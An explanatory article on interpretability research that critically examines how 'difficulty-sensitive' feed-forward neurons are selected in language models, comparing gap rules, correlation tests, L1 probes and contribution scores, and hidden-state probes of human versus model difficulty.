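# Difficulty-Sensitive Neurons in the Feed-Forward Layers of Transformers

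## What is a feed-forward neuron, and what makes an input hard for a model?

A difficulty-sensitive neuron is a unit inside a language model whose average activation differs between easy problems and hard ones. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (Yoon, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) named these units and used them to decide how many answers a model should sample for each problem. A model processes the whole prompt before it starts to answer, so estimating difficulty at that point takes little extra computation and lets whoever runs the model reserve long or repeated attempts for the problems that need them. It is hard to determine whether individual neurons carry such an estimate, partly because researchers use both "neuron" and "difficulty" to mean several different things.

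### From prompt to hidden state

Nearly all well-known language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are pieces roughly the size of a short word. It gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers that each add to it. The running total is called the token's hidden state, or residual stream.

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes attention as moving information between token positions, while the feed-forward part works on each token separately and extracts most of the features from the text. Attention lets the last token of a maths question carry information about a number at the beginning.

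A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs another pass, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. The first pass covers the entire prompt, and measurements of difficulty made before the answer come from that pass. Researchers usually take them at or near the last token of the prompt, because tokens in these models can't attend to later ones, so earlier positions have no information about the rest of the question.

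### The gated feed-forward layer

In the original transformer, a feed-forward layer has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) describe each hidden unit as having an input vector (its "key") and an output vector (its "value"). The unit's activation is a single number set by the match between its key and the incoming hidden state. The layer's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its unit's activation.

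Recent models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma use a gated version, for which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, wrote down the formulas. Each neuron now has two input vectors instead of one. For neuron $i$ and a normalised hidden state $x$,

$$a_i(x) = g(w_i^{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,\times\,(w_i^{\text{up}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i .$$

The first factor is the gate value, the output of a smooth function $g$ that stays close to zero for negative inputs and leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged. The second factor is the up-projection value, a dot product that can be positive or negative. Their product $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, and $v_i$ is its output vector. Suppose the gate's dot product is 2.0 and the up-projection value is −1.5. With the GELU function that Gemma models use, the gate value is about 1.95 and the activation is about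 −2.9, so the layer subtracts about 2.9 times $v_i$ from the token's hidden state. If the gate's dot product were −2.0 instead, the gate value would be about −0.05 and the neuron would contribute almost nothing.

Nobody designed the gate to detect anything. Shazeer tried several variants and found that two gated ones predicted held-out text best. He attributed their success to "divine benevolence" because he had no explanation for it.

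Gating makes it harder to say what it means for a neuron to "fire" on hard problems. In the older layers that Geva and colleagues studied, an activation was zero or positive, and between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 units were active on a typical input. A gated neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, and a strong activation can be negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) also point out, in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, that flipping the signs of both a neuron's up-projection vector and its output vector reverses the sign of its activation but leaves the layer's output unchanged. Whether a neuron's activation goes up or down on hard problems is therefore partly a convention of how the weights are stored. Averaging can also hide a neuron's response, because a neuron at +3 on half of the hard problems and −3 on the other half has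 the same mean as one that stays at zero.

Gemma 3 4B is a small open model from Google that Yoon and colleagues and several other groups have studied. The configuration in Gemma's code library gives it a hidden state 2,560 numbers wide and 10,240 neurons in each of its 34 feed-forward layers, or 348,160 neurons in total. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) start their search from the same number in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. Each neuron has three vectors of 2,560 weights, so together the neurons have about 2.67 billion weights. That is 83% of the 3,209 million non-embedding parameters that the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists for the language part of the model. The configuration also includes a normalisation step after each feed-forward layer, which rescales the sum in the formula before it is added to the hidden state. One neuron's effect therefore depends on the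 size of what the other neurons contribute.

### Three things that go by the name of neuron

A neuron in the strict sense is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. It has one activation per token, the $a_i$ above. Gurnee and colleagues use "neuron" in this sense, to refer to the values just after the nonlinearity.

Other researchers use "neuron" for a coordinate of the layer's output, or of the hidden state, which has the same width. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, look for difficulty signals in "all 5,120 neurons in the feed-forward output" of one layer of a Qwen model. Each of these output coordinates combines contributions from every hidden unit in the layer. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) counts 2,048 neurons per layer for Gemma 2B, which is the width of the hidden state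 according to *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on that model. Yoon and colleagues write of "FFN activations" without specifying whether they mean hidden units or output coordinates. For Gemma 3 4B, the first reading gives 10,240 candidate neurons per layer and the second gives 2,560.

A hidden unit may mean something by itself, because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, and mixing the units before that step would change what the layer computes. The same reasoning doesn't apply to hidden-state coordinates. Every component that takes the hidden state as input, or adds to it, does so through a full weight matrix, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that computes the same outputs with entirely different coordinates. By that argument, a single coordinate should be no more meaningful than a random direction.

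In practice, some hidden-state coordinates take extreme values, up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In their test model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among 1,280 coordinates. They ruled out the normalisation step, found strong evidence against rounding error, and provisionally attributed the outliers to the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights in training, because it treats each stored weight separately. The outliers therefore seem to be a by-product of training, which is only a weak reason to expect any one coordinate to represent difficulty.

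The remaining candidate is a direction, which is a weighted combination of many units or coordinates. Models seem to need directions because they represent more features than they have neurons, a form of compression called superposition. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers represent the compound "social security" through a combination of neurons, each of which also responds to many unrelated phrases. Even a hidden unit with a recognisable pattern tends to have more than one. Geva and colleagues had graduate students inspect the texts that most strongly activated 160 sampled units, and the students found at least one pattern for every unit and 3.6 on average. A model could therefore represent difficulty clearly along a direction without having a single neuron for it.

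### Four ways to call a problem hard

The simplest measure of difficulty is a grade. MATH, a widely used collection of competition mathematics problems, grades each problem from level 1 to level 5, and Yoon and colleagues take their difficulty labels from it. Grades are easy to obtain and need no test data, but they are coarse, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

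Item response theory, a method from educational testing, replaces the grade with test results. In its basic form each test-taker $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each problem $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$, and the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A test-taker whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The chance rises to 88% if their ability is two units higher and falls to 12% if it is two units lower. Statisticians estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of who solved which problems, so a problem that only strong students solved is rated hard even if the class as a whole was strong. Measuring difficulty for humans requires human test-takers or a human grader. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses about 4,000 problems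 from the AMC, an American school mathematics contest, with difficulty scores from 0 to 1 that come from the students who took it. The same formula can also be fit to language models, as Huang and colleagues did, and their scores describe what is hard for a population of models.

Model difficulty is about one model. Sample $K$ answers to the same problem and count the correct ones:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{K} .$$

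The lower the success rate $\hat{s}$, the harder the problem is for that model. The estimate is noisy when $K$ is small. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the standard error is about 0.22 with five samples and 0.07 with 50. Lugoloobi and colleagues could draw 50 samples per problem for small Qwen models but only five for the larger GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. This noise limits how well any predictor can appear to perform, because the random variation in five samples is unpredictable.

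The success rate also depends on the settings and on what counts as success. A model that solves a problem in 40% of single attempts will get at least one correct answer in five independent attempts 92% of the time. Taking a majority vote over the five gives a different rate, which depends on whether the wrong answers agree with each other.

The last of the four measures is reasoning length, the number of tokens a model writes before its answer. It is easy to collect and doesn't require a known correct answer. However, it measures the model's effort, some of which may not help it reach the answer.

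One example is the problem of finding the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026. The full number has more than 1,700 digits, so multiplying it out by hand is impractical. The shortcut is to notice that 7⁴ = 2,401 ends in 01, which means the last two digits repeat every four powers. Dividing 2026 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer is 7² = 49. The following measurements are invented for illustration. A textbook editor grades the problem level 3. Few students spot the shortcut in a contest, and the fitted human difficulty is 0.8 out of 1. A large model that was trained on hundreds of such problems solves it in all 50 samples. It still writes 1,200 tokens each time, four times its usual length for routine algebra, because it works out the cycle and then checks it twice.

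So the problem is of medium difficulty by grade, hard by test results and reasoning length, and trivial by success rate. If we replaced the large model with a small one that succeeds in 4 samples out of 50, the problem would be very hard by success rate, although its grade and the students' results would stay the same. A neuron that distinguishes this prompt from an easy one would count as correct under some of these labels and as wrong under others.

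Real data give some support to the example's gap between length and failure. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B writes more on problems that students find hard, even when the model reliably solves them. They conclude that length reflects human difficulty and not the model's own risk of failure. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because their plots also associate longer outputs with lower success rates. It is safer to say that length reflects both.

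### Probes and their scores

To find out whether activations contain a difficulty signal, researchers train a probe: a small classifier or regression that takes a model's activations as input while the model's own weights stay frozen. The usual choice is linear. For a vector of activations $h$, the estimated probability that a problem is hard is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) .$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the estimates fit a set of labelled problems. The offset is unrelated to the difficulty $b_j$ above. If two neurons have activations of 1.2 and −0.5, with weights of 2 and 1 and an offset of −1, the sum is 0.9 and the probability is about 0.71. To predict a continuous quantity such as a success rate, one leaves out $\sigma$ and fits an ordinary regression.

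A linear probe is deliberately limited to a weighted sum of the activations, so it cannot solve the maths problem on its own. It can still overfit. A probe on all 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B would have far more weights than any of these studies has training problems, so it could fit even random labels. Only its score on problems kept out of training therefore counts as evidence. A penalty on large weights also reduces overfitting. A sparse probe is restricted further, to a small number of neurons (at most $k$ in the version of Gurnee and colleagues). Testing every neuron individually is feasible, but testing every pair is impractical because Gemma 3 4B has about 61 billion of them. In practice, researchers first rank the neurons by a simpler measure, such as the difference in mean activation between the two classes.

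Two scores recur in this research. Spearman correlation compares rankings. Say the true order of five problems from easiest to hardest is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a probe gives them the ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four problems are off by one place, the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5\,(5^2 - 1)} = 0.8 .$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and an unrelated one about 0. The score depends only on the order, so a probe can score 1 even if every difficulty value it predicts is far off.

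AUROC, which is used with yes-or-no labels, is the probability that a randomly chosen hard problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen easy one. Suppose two hard problems score 0.9 and 0.4, and three easy ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Five of the six hard-easy pairs are in the right order (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5. For a single gated neuron, an AUROC of 0.17 would be just as informative as 0.83, because the neuron's sign is a convention and we can reverse the sign of the score.

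### Decodable, localised, used

A high probe score supports only the claim that difficulty is decodable, meaning that the activations can be used to estimate it for new problems. This holds even if the probe detects only the length of the prompt or the word "prove", both of which leave traces in the activations.

Claiming that the signal is localised in particular neurons requires further evidence. The selected neurons should predict difficulty about as well as the whole network and clearly better than a random set of the same size. A search on new data should also find the same neurons. Cavus and colleagues point out, for neurons linked to hallucination, that when many neurons have correlated activations, a sparse probe picks one of them more or less arbitrarily. That neuron then looks special, even though others in the group would have worked as well.

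A probe score cannot establish that the model uses the difficulty signal, because a probe only observes. To test this, researchers have to switch neurons off (ablation) or add a vector to the activations (steering), then check whether the model's behaviour changes more than it does under a random change of the same size. For this reason, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) run separate experiments for reading a failure and for controlling it in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*. Researchers also have to choose a behaviour that can show whether the neuron's effect is related to difficulty. Accuracy on hard maths problems is not enough, because switching off a neuron that helps with arithmetic will lower it whether or not the neuron has anything to do with difficulty.

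## How are difficulty-sensitive neurons found, and does the selection rule work?

Yoon and colleagues find difficulty-sensitive neurons in the first stage of their method, ACTSC (Activation-Informed Difficulty-Aware Self-Consistency). Self-consistency means sampling several answers to one problem and taking the most frequent, and ACTSC uses the neurons to decide which problems get more than one sample. The search is quick, taking 138.7 seconds for Qwen2.5-7B, plus 5.9 seconds to train a probe on the result. Its weak point is the selection rule, which, as printed, would keep about half of a model's neurons or more even if none of them were related to difficulty.

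### From graded problems to a probe

ACTSC starts from MATH problems and their grades. Yoon and colleagues run each problem through the model once and record the feed-forward activations at the last input token.

All three of their models are instruction-tuned, meaning trained to respond to users' requests, and such models usually expect a fixed template around the question. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, look for hallucination-related neurons at the same position, the last prompt token, and note that in their setup this token belongs to the template, not the question. If the same is true of ACTSC, the last token is identical for every problem, so any difference between its activations on easy and hard problems must have reached it through attention.

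The next step is to compare averages. For each neuron $n$ and a cut-off level $\theta$, Yoon and colleagues subtract the neuron's mean activation on problems above the cut-off from its mean on problems at or below it:

$$\text{gap}(n,\theta) = \text{mean}[a_n \mid d \le \theta] - \text{mean}[a_n \mid d > \theta],$$

where $d$ is the problem's level. They do this at two cut-offs, $\theta_{\text{easy}}$ and $\theta_{\text{hard}}$, and keep every neuron with a positive gap at either one:

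$$S = \{n : \text{gap}(n,\theta_{\text{easy}}) > 0\} \,\cup\, \{n : \text{gap}(n,\theta_{\text{hard}}) > 0\}.$$

Yoon and colleagues then collect the activations of the neurons in $S$ and normalise them, because some neurons have much larger activations than others. They don't give the normalisation formula. They then train a logistic probe to output the probability that a problem is hard. They label problems at or below $\theta_{\text{easy}}$ as 0 and those at or above $\theta_{\text{hard}}$ as 1, and leave out the levels in between, whose labels they consider less certain.

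Anyone reproducing this has to guess at some details. Yoon and colleagues define level 1 as easy and level 5 as hard, which suggests cut-offs of 1 and 5, but MATH has no problems above level 5, so the gap at 5 would compare all the problems with an empty group. Their algorithm listing also labels every problem below $\theta_{\text{hard}}$ as 0, including the intermediate ones that their text leaves out.

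### Four neurons and six problems

The following activations are invented. The six problems have levels 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5. The cut-offs are 1, which separates level 1 from the higher levels, and 4, which separates level 5 from the lower ones.

| Neuron | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5 | Gap at 1 | Gap at 4 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +1.30 | +1.25 | yes |
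| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −1.25 | −1.30 | no |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.05 | −0.05 | yes |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.40 | +0.40 | yes |

For neuron A, the mean on the two level 1 problems is 1.9 and the mean on the other four is 0.6, so the gap at level 1 is 1.3. A is a good difficulty neuron, and the rule keeps it.

The rule gives poor results for the other three neurons. Neuron B follows difficulty as closely as A, but the rule drops it because it is more active on harder problems. C is noise, but the rule selects it because of a gap of 0.05. D responds to problems of medium difficulty, so its gap is positive at one cut-off and negative at the other. A probe trained only on levels 1 and 5 can't use D, because D's activation is 0.2 on all four problems at those levels.

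That leaves only A to separate the easy problems from the hard ones. Suppose we normalise A by subtracting its mean over the four training problems (1.05) and dividing by its standard deviation (0.86). With a weight of −2 on A, zero on C and D, and no offset, the probe gives the level 1 problems probabilities of 0.10 and 0.15 of being hard, and the level 5 problems 0.85 and 0.90. It gives the level 2 problem 0.41 and the level 4 problem 0.64, although it was not trained on either. A probe trained on the extremes can therefore rank the levels in between, as long as some neuron's activation changes steadily with difficulty.

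Dropping B does little harm to this probe, which can put a negative weight on A, but it affects any claim about which neurons are sensitive to difficulty. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is only a convention. If B were stored with the opposite sign, its gaps would be +1.25 and +1.30, and the printed rule would keep it. If the activations are those of hidden units, the rule selects about half of the responsive neurons, and which half depends on how the weights happen to be stored.

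### How many neurons pass by chance

Neuron C was selected because the rule doesn't require a gap to be larger than sampling noise. For a neuron unrelated to difficulty, each gap is the difference between two averages of the same quantity, so it is positive about half the time. The rule selects a neuron if either of its two gaps is positive. An unrelated neuron would therefore pass about three quarters of the time if the gaps were independent, and about half the time if they always had the same sign. The gaps come from the same problems and are positively correlated, so the actual pass rate is between these two values.

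With many problems, both gaps are approximately normally distributed, and we can calculate the chance exactly. Let $p_1$ be the share of problems at or below the lower cut-off and $p_2$ the share at or below the upper one. Then

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{3}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{(1-p_1)\,p_2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the gaps. With equal numbers of problems at each level and cut-offs of 1 and 4, $p_1$ is 0.2, $p_2$ is 0.8 and $\rho$ is 0.25. An unrelated neuron then passes 71% of the time.

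Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 feed-forward neurons. If none of them responded to difficulty, the rule would still keep an expected 174,000 to 261,000 of them, and about 247,000 with the cut-offs above. Correlations between neurons make the actual count less predictable but don't change its expected value. If "FFN activations" means output coordinates, there are 87,040 candidates and the rule would keep an expected 43,500 to 65,300. Neurons that do respond to difficulty would not shrink the set much, since their signs are largely a convention and many of their gaps should be positive.

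A set with more than half of the feed-forward neurons does not match Yoon and colleagues' description. They call their set "highly sparse" compared with all the feed-forward neurons, and say it contains only the core neurons that help tell difficulty levels apart.

One possible explanation is a misprint. If the set for $\theta_{\text{hard}}$ was meant to contain neurons that are more active on hard problems, its condition should be a negative gap. This would include B, but it would also make the rule even more permissive, because an unrelated neuron would pass 79% of the time under the same assumptions. Alternatively, $\theta_{\text{hard}}$ may really have been 5. Most numerical software returns an undefined value for the mean of an empty group, and an undefined value fails the test, so only the neurons from the lower cut-off would remain, which is still half of the network.

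A third possibility is that Yoon and colleagues applied a stricter cut-off and didn't report it. They describe the set as sparse, which makes an unreported filter plausible, but nobody can check this from the paper. The only version on record, posted on 10 February 2026, gives no cut-off values, no count of the selected neurons and no minimum gap, and it has no appendix or link to code.

The usual version of this rule avoids most of these problems. It scores each neuron by the absolute difference between its class means and keeps the $k$ neurons with the highest scores. With $k = 2$, it selects A and B from the table at either cut-off. Gurnee and colleagues list this score among several standard ones and recommend it when speed matters most. It takes no more computation than the ACTSC rule. However, it favours neurons with large, variable activations, whose means differ more by chance, so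 it makes sense to divide each difference by the neuron's standard deviation before ranking.

### What the validation plots establish

Yoon and colleagues check their probe with two plots. The first shows the distribution of the probe's logits (the weighted sums before conversion to probabilities). The centre of the distribution rises from level 1 to level 5 of MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and is higher still for the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a harder American contest with 30 problems per edition. The second plot shows that, as the MATH level increases, a probe for Qwen2.5-7B classifies a larger share of problems as hard.

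The AIME result is more convincing than the MATH-500 result. MATH dates from 2021, so the probe's training data can't have included contest problems from 2024 and 2025. Yoon and colleagues don't report which part of MATH they trained on or whether they excluded MATH-500's test problems. If they trained on those problems, overfitting could explain much of the rise. The rise across levels 2, 3 and 4 would still be informative if the probe was trained only on the easiest and hardest levels, but the algorithm listing doesn't specify this either.

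Even taken at face value, both plots show only that a probe can decode difficulty from a large set of activations, not that the selected neurons are special. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) criticises earlier work for confusing the quality of a neuron ranking with the quality of the classifier trained on the top neurons. A good classifier can do well with poorly chosen neurons, so the paper pairs each ranking with two classifiers, at least one of which has no connection to how the ranking was made.

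Four comparisons would have helped, and Yoon and colleagues report none of them:

- **Random neurons.** A probe on an equally large random set would show whether the selection adds anything. This comparison only works if the selected set is small. If the set holds 71% of the neurons, a random set of the same size will share about 71% of its members with it, and the two probes will perform similarly whatever the rule does.
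- **A full layer.** A probe on every activation in a layer, or on the hidden state, would show how much of the readable signal the selected neurons retain.
- **The text alone.** AIME and MATH problems differ in style as well as in difficulty, and harder MATH problems may be longer or use different terms. A classifier that uses only prompt length and word counts would show how much of the rise needs a language model at all.
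- **Single neurons.** The AUROC of the best individual neuron, on problems that played no part in choosing it, would show whether any one unit deserves the name "difficulty-sensitive".

They don't report an AUROC or a rank correlation for the whole probe either, so readers can't compare it with probes from other studies. ACTSC's sampling savings don't replace these tests, because any probe that ranks problems reasonably well could produce those savings, whichever neurons it used.

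Derogar Odolou and colleagues use a fuller set of controls. They select neurons on one collection of factual prompts, then test them on two other question sets, refitting the probe's weights but keeping the same neurons. On the original collection, they compare the selected neurons with the lowest-ranked ones, with neurons that vary a lot but have low scores, with 50 random draws of the same size, and with the final layer's output and hidden state. The random draws were the control that mattered, because they did slightly better on average than the selected neurons in all three models. They also beat the final-layer probes, so without the random draws the selection would have looked successful. The study targeted hallucination, not difficulty, so the result doesn't apply directly to ACTSC, but it shows that a good probe score can be misleading evidence for a selection rule.

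### Correlation with a false-discovery correction

Researchers have used at least three other kinds of rule to select neurons. Huang and colleagues use the one closest to a textbook statistical test. For a set of planning problems, they compute the Pearson correlation, a measure of linear agreement from −1 to 1, between each of the 5,120 output coordinates of one layer in Qwen3.5 27B and the problems' difficulty scores.

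Each correlation has a p-value, the probability of seeing one at least that strong if the coordinate had no relation to difficulty. Keeping everything below 0.05 would admit 5% of the unrelated coordinates, or about 256 out of 5,120. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this by controlling the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the neurons it keeps. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $k$ for which

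$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and keeps the first $k$ neurons. With $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 5% of the selected neurons should be false alarms on average, provided that the tests are independent or positively related.

In the invented example, A has a correlation of −0.98 with level and B has +0.98, both with p-values of about 0.0007. C has a correlation of 0.17 and a p-value of 0.74, and D has a correlation of zero. The p-value limits for ranks 1 to 4 are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the procedure keeps A and B and drops the others. If every neuron in a network were unrelated to difficulty, the procedure would usually keep none, whereas the printed gap rule would keep more than half.

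This test is easy to pass, though, because it detects whether a relationship exists, not how strong it is. With about 1,000 problems, a correlation of 0.06 has a p-value close to 0.05 but accounts for less than 0.4% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Huang and colleagues had 1,040 problems, and 4,960 of the 5,120 coordinates passed for at least one of their two difficulty scores. To get a small set, they took the 50 strongest for each score. They repeated this selection within each round of cross-validation so that the test problems didn't influence it.

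A rule based on Pearson correlation would also miss neurons like D, which respond to one part of the range. And it scores each neuron separately, so it misses neurons that are only useful in combination. Suppose one neuron responds to both difficulty and prompt length, and another responds to length alone. If length is unrelated to difficulty, the second neuron's correlation with difficulty is zero, but subtracting its activation from the first's would still give a cleaner measure of difficulty.

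A stricter variant adds a minimum effect size. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses this approach to find neurons that distinguish machine-written from human text. A neuron qualifies only if its individual AUROC is above 0.7 or below 0.3 and it passes a significance test with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed p-value by the number of neurons tested. Applied to difficulty, this rule would exclude the thousands of neurons with significant but tiny correlations, so it would miss a signal made up of many weak contributions.

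### L1-penalised probes

Instead of testing neurons one at a time, we can train a single probe on all of them and make it expensive to use many. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, do this to find neurons associated with hallucination. Their probe minimises

$$-\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j |w_j| .$$

The first term measures how badly the probe fits the labels. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. A weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero improves the fit by more than $\lambda$ per unit of weight. Most neurons don't meet that condition, so the probe ignores them. The more common L2 penalty adds up the squared weights. It is almost zero for a small weight, so it leaves most weights small but not zero.

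The strength $\lambda$ determines how many neurons are selected. Gao and colleagues choose it by trying several values and, for each, adding the probe's accuracy on held-out data to the model's accuracy on trivia questions after they suppress the selected neurons. They include the trivia score to exclude neurons that the model needs for other purposes. The size of the set therefore depends partly on how suppressing the neurons affects trivia accuracy, and not only on how well they predict hallucination.

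Using this rule for difficulty would require measuring the neurons at a different point. Gao and colleagues measure them while the model is writing its answer and train the probe to separate the tokens of wrong answers from everything else. A difficulty estimate is needed before the model answers, so the natural place to measure is the last prompt token. They also keep only neurons with positive weights, which for difficulty would exclude neurons that contribute more on easy problems.

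An L1 probe mainly misses duplicates, because it picks more or less arbitrarily among correlated neurons. In the example, A and B are almost exact mirror images, so it would keep one and drop the other. It is therefore useful for building a small detector but poor at listing all the neurons that respond to difficulty. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, the L1 probe needed only 58 to 74 neurons for four of the text generators to match or beat sets of 238 to 784 chosen by individual AUROC.

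Cavus and colleagues propose three checks for this problem. The first is to look for unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones (above 0.7 or below -0.7). The second is to repeat the selection on resampled training data and measure how much the selected sets overlap. The third is to refit the probe with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across similar neurons, and see whether the same neurons still rank highest. When they applied the checks to Gao and colleagues' method in Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a close match outside the set. Each check needs at most a few extra rounds of probe training, so all three would be easy to run on difficulty-sensitive neurons.

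### Ranking by contribution to the layer's output

A neuron's activation doesn't show how much it changes the hidden state, because that also depends on the length of its output vector. An activation of 5 with an output vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.5, while an activation of 1 with an output vector of length 2 adds one of length 2. Several groups therefore rank neurons by their contribution,

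$$c_i = |a_i| \, \lVert v_i \rVert ,$$

or by this number divided by the length of the whole layer's output, as Gao and colleagues do before they fit their L1 probe.

Ke and colleagues use contributions to select neurons for detecting mistakes in tool use, such as calling a search engine unnecessarily. They average each neuron's contribution over the cases where the model made the mistake, and separately over the cases where it acted correctly. They then combine the top 3% of neurons by each average. For difficulty, the two averages would be taken over hard and easy problems.

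If all four neurons in the example have output vectors of length 1, the rule works well. It selects B for level 5 problems, with an average contribution of 1.9, and A for level 1. But if C's output vector has length 4, its average contribution is 2.4 on both levels, so the rule selects C for both instead of A and B. The rule finds neurons with large contributions on hard problems or on easy problems, and a neuron can have large contributions on both without responding to difficulty.

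In practice, the two lists overlap heavily. In Gemma 3 4B, the top 3% is 10,445 neurons, so two lists with no neurons in common would give a combined set of 20,890. For unnecessary tool calls, Ke and colleagues' combined set has 13,205 neurons, so the lists share 74% of their neurons. For calls with wrong arguments, the combined set has 11,184, and they share 93%. Most of the selected neurons are there because they contribute a lot in both kinds of case. Ke and colleagues don't claim that the set is better for detection than random neurons, and they found no meaningful advantage. They use it mainly to build steering directions.

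Derogar Odolou and colleagues combine contribution with the difference between class means. Their score is

$$R_i = \left|\,\text{mean}[\delta_i \mid \text{hallucinated}] - \text{mean}[\delta_i \mid \text{truthful}]\,\right| \times \lVert v_i \rVert ,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the neuron's activation minus its gate's dot product, a variant they chose because it gave the best results overall among the three they tried. With plain activations in place of $\delta_i$ and hard and easy problems in place of the two classes, this is close to a repaired version of the ACTSC rule. The absolute value treats A and B alike, and a top-$k$ cut-off limits the size of the set. Even with an output vector of length 4, C would score only 0.2 at the lower cut-off, against 1.3 for A. The score still takes no account of how much a neuron varies within each class, so it can rank a neuron with a large but erratic difference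 above one with a small difference that holds for nearly every problem.

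## What can be read from the whole hidden state, and whose difficulty is it?

Any set of difficulty-sensitive neurons needs a benchmark, and the natural one is a linear probe on a complete hidden state at the end of the prompt. Probing the hidden state and reading the neurons both take one forward pass, but the probe doesn't require selecting units.

Hidden-state probes predict how hard people find a problem much better than they predict how often the model itself fails.

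### Human difficulty in 60 models

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained difficulty probes on 60 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their labels came from Easy2Hard-Bench, which adds difficulty scores to existing benchmarks. The scores for AMC problems and for programming problems from the contest site Codeforces are based on human results, while those for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, are based on language models' results on a public leaderboard.

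They sampled 500 problems from each dataset, recorded the hidden state at every layer and at each template token after the question, and fitted a separate probe for every combination. The best probes reached a Spearman correlation of 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K, averaged over five held-out fifths of the data. These results are slightly inflated because they chose the best layer and position by the same scores. The inflation can't have been large on AMC, because a follow-up that chose the layer and position on separate data still reached 0.87.

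Model size made little difference. Every model tested on AMC scored between 0.82 and 0.88. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law to the gap between each score and a perfect 1. Its exponent for AMC was 0.045, so a model ten times larger closes only about 10% of the gap. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 0.85 on AMC, although in the follow-up it solved only about 6% of past AIME problems in single attempts. So a model's hidden state can show which competition problems students find hard even if the model can't solve most of them. The topic of a problem, the number of conditions and the style of the question all correlate with students' results, and a model can represent these without finding the solution. A classifier that uses only word counts reaches 0.72 to 0.74 on the AMC labels.

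Lugoloobi and Russell interpret the lower GSM8K score as evidence that models encode human difficulty better than model-derived difficulty. But the two datasets differ in more than the source of their labels. GSM8K problems are all fairly easy, which leaves less variation for a probe to detect. Their difficulty labels also describe difficulty for a population of other models, not for the model being probed.

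### The same problems with both kinds of label

Lugoloobi and colleagues removed that confound by training two probes on the same AMC problems, one to predict the students' difficulty score and the other the model's own success rate. They used 640 problems for training, 160 for choosing the layer, token position and penalty, and 2,975 for a single final test. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the linear probes.

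| Model | Human difficulty | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Human difficulty is easier to read than the model's success rate in every row. Noisy labels can't be the main reason for the gap in the Qwen models, since their success rates come from 50 samples per problem. For GPT-OSS-20B, human difficulty stays almost as readable as effort rises, while the success-rate probe gets steadily worse.

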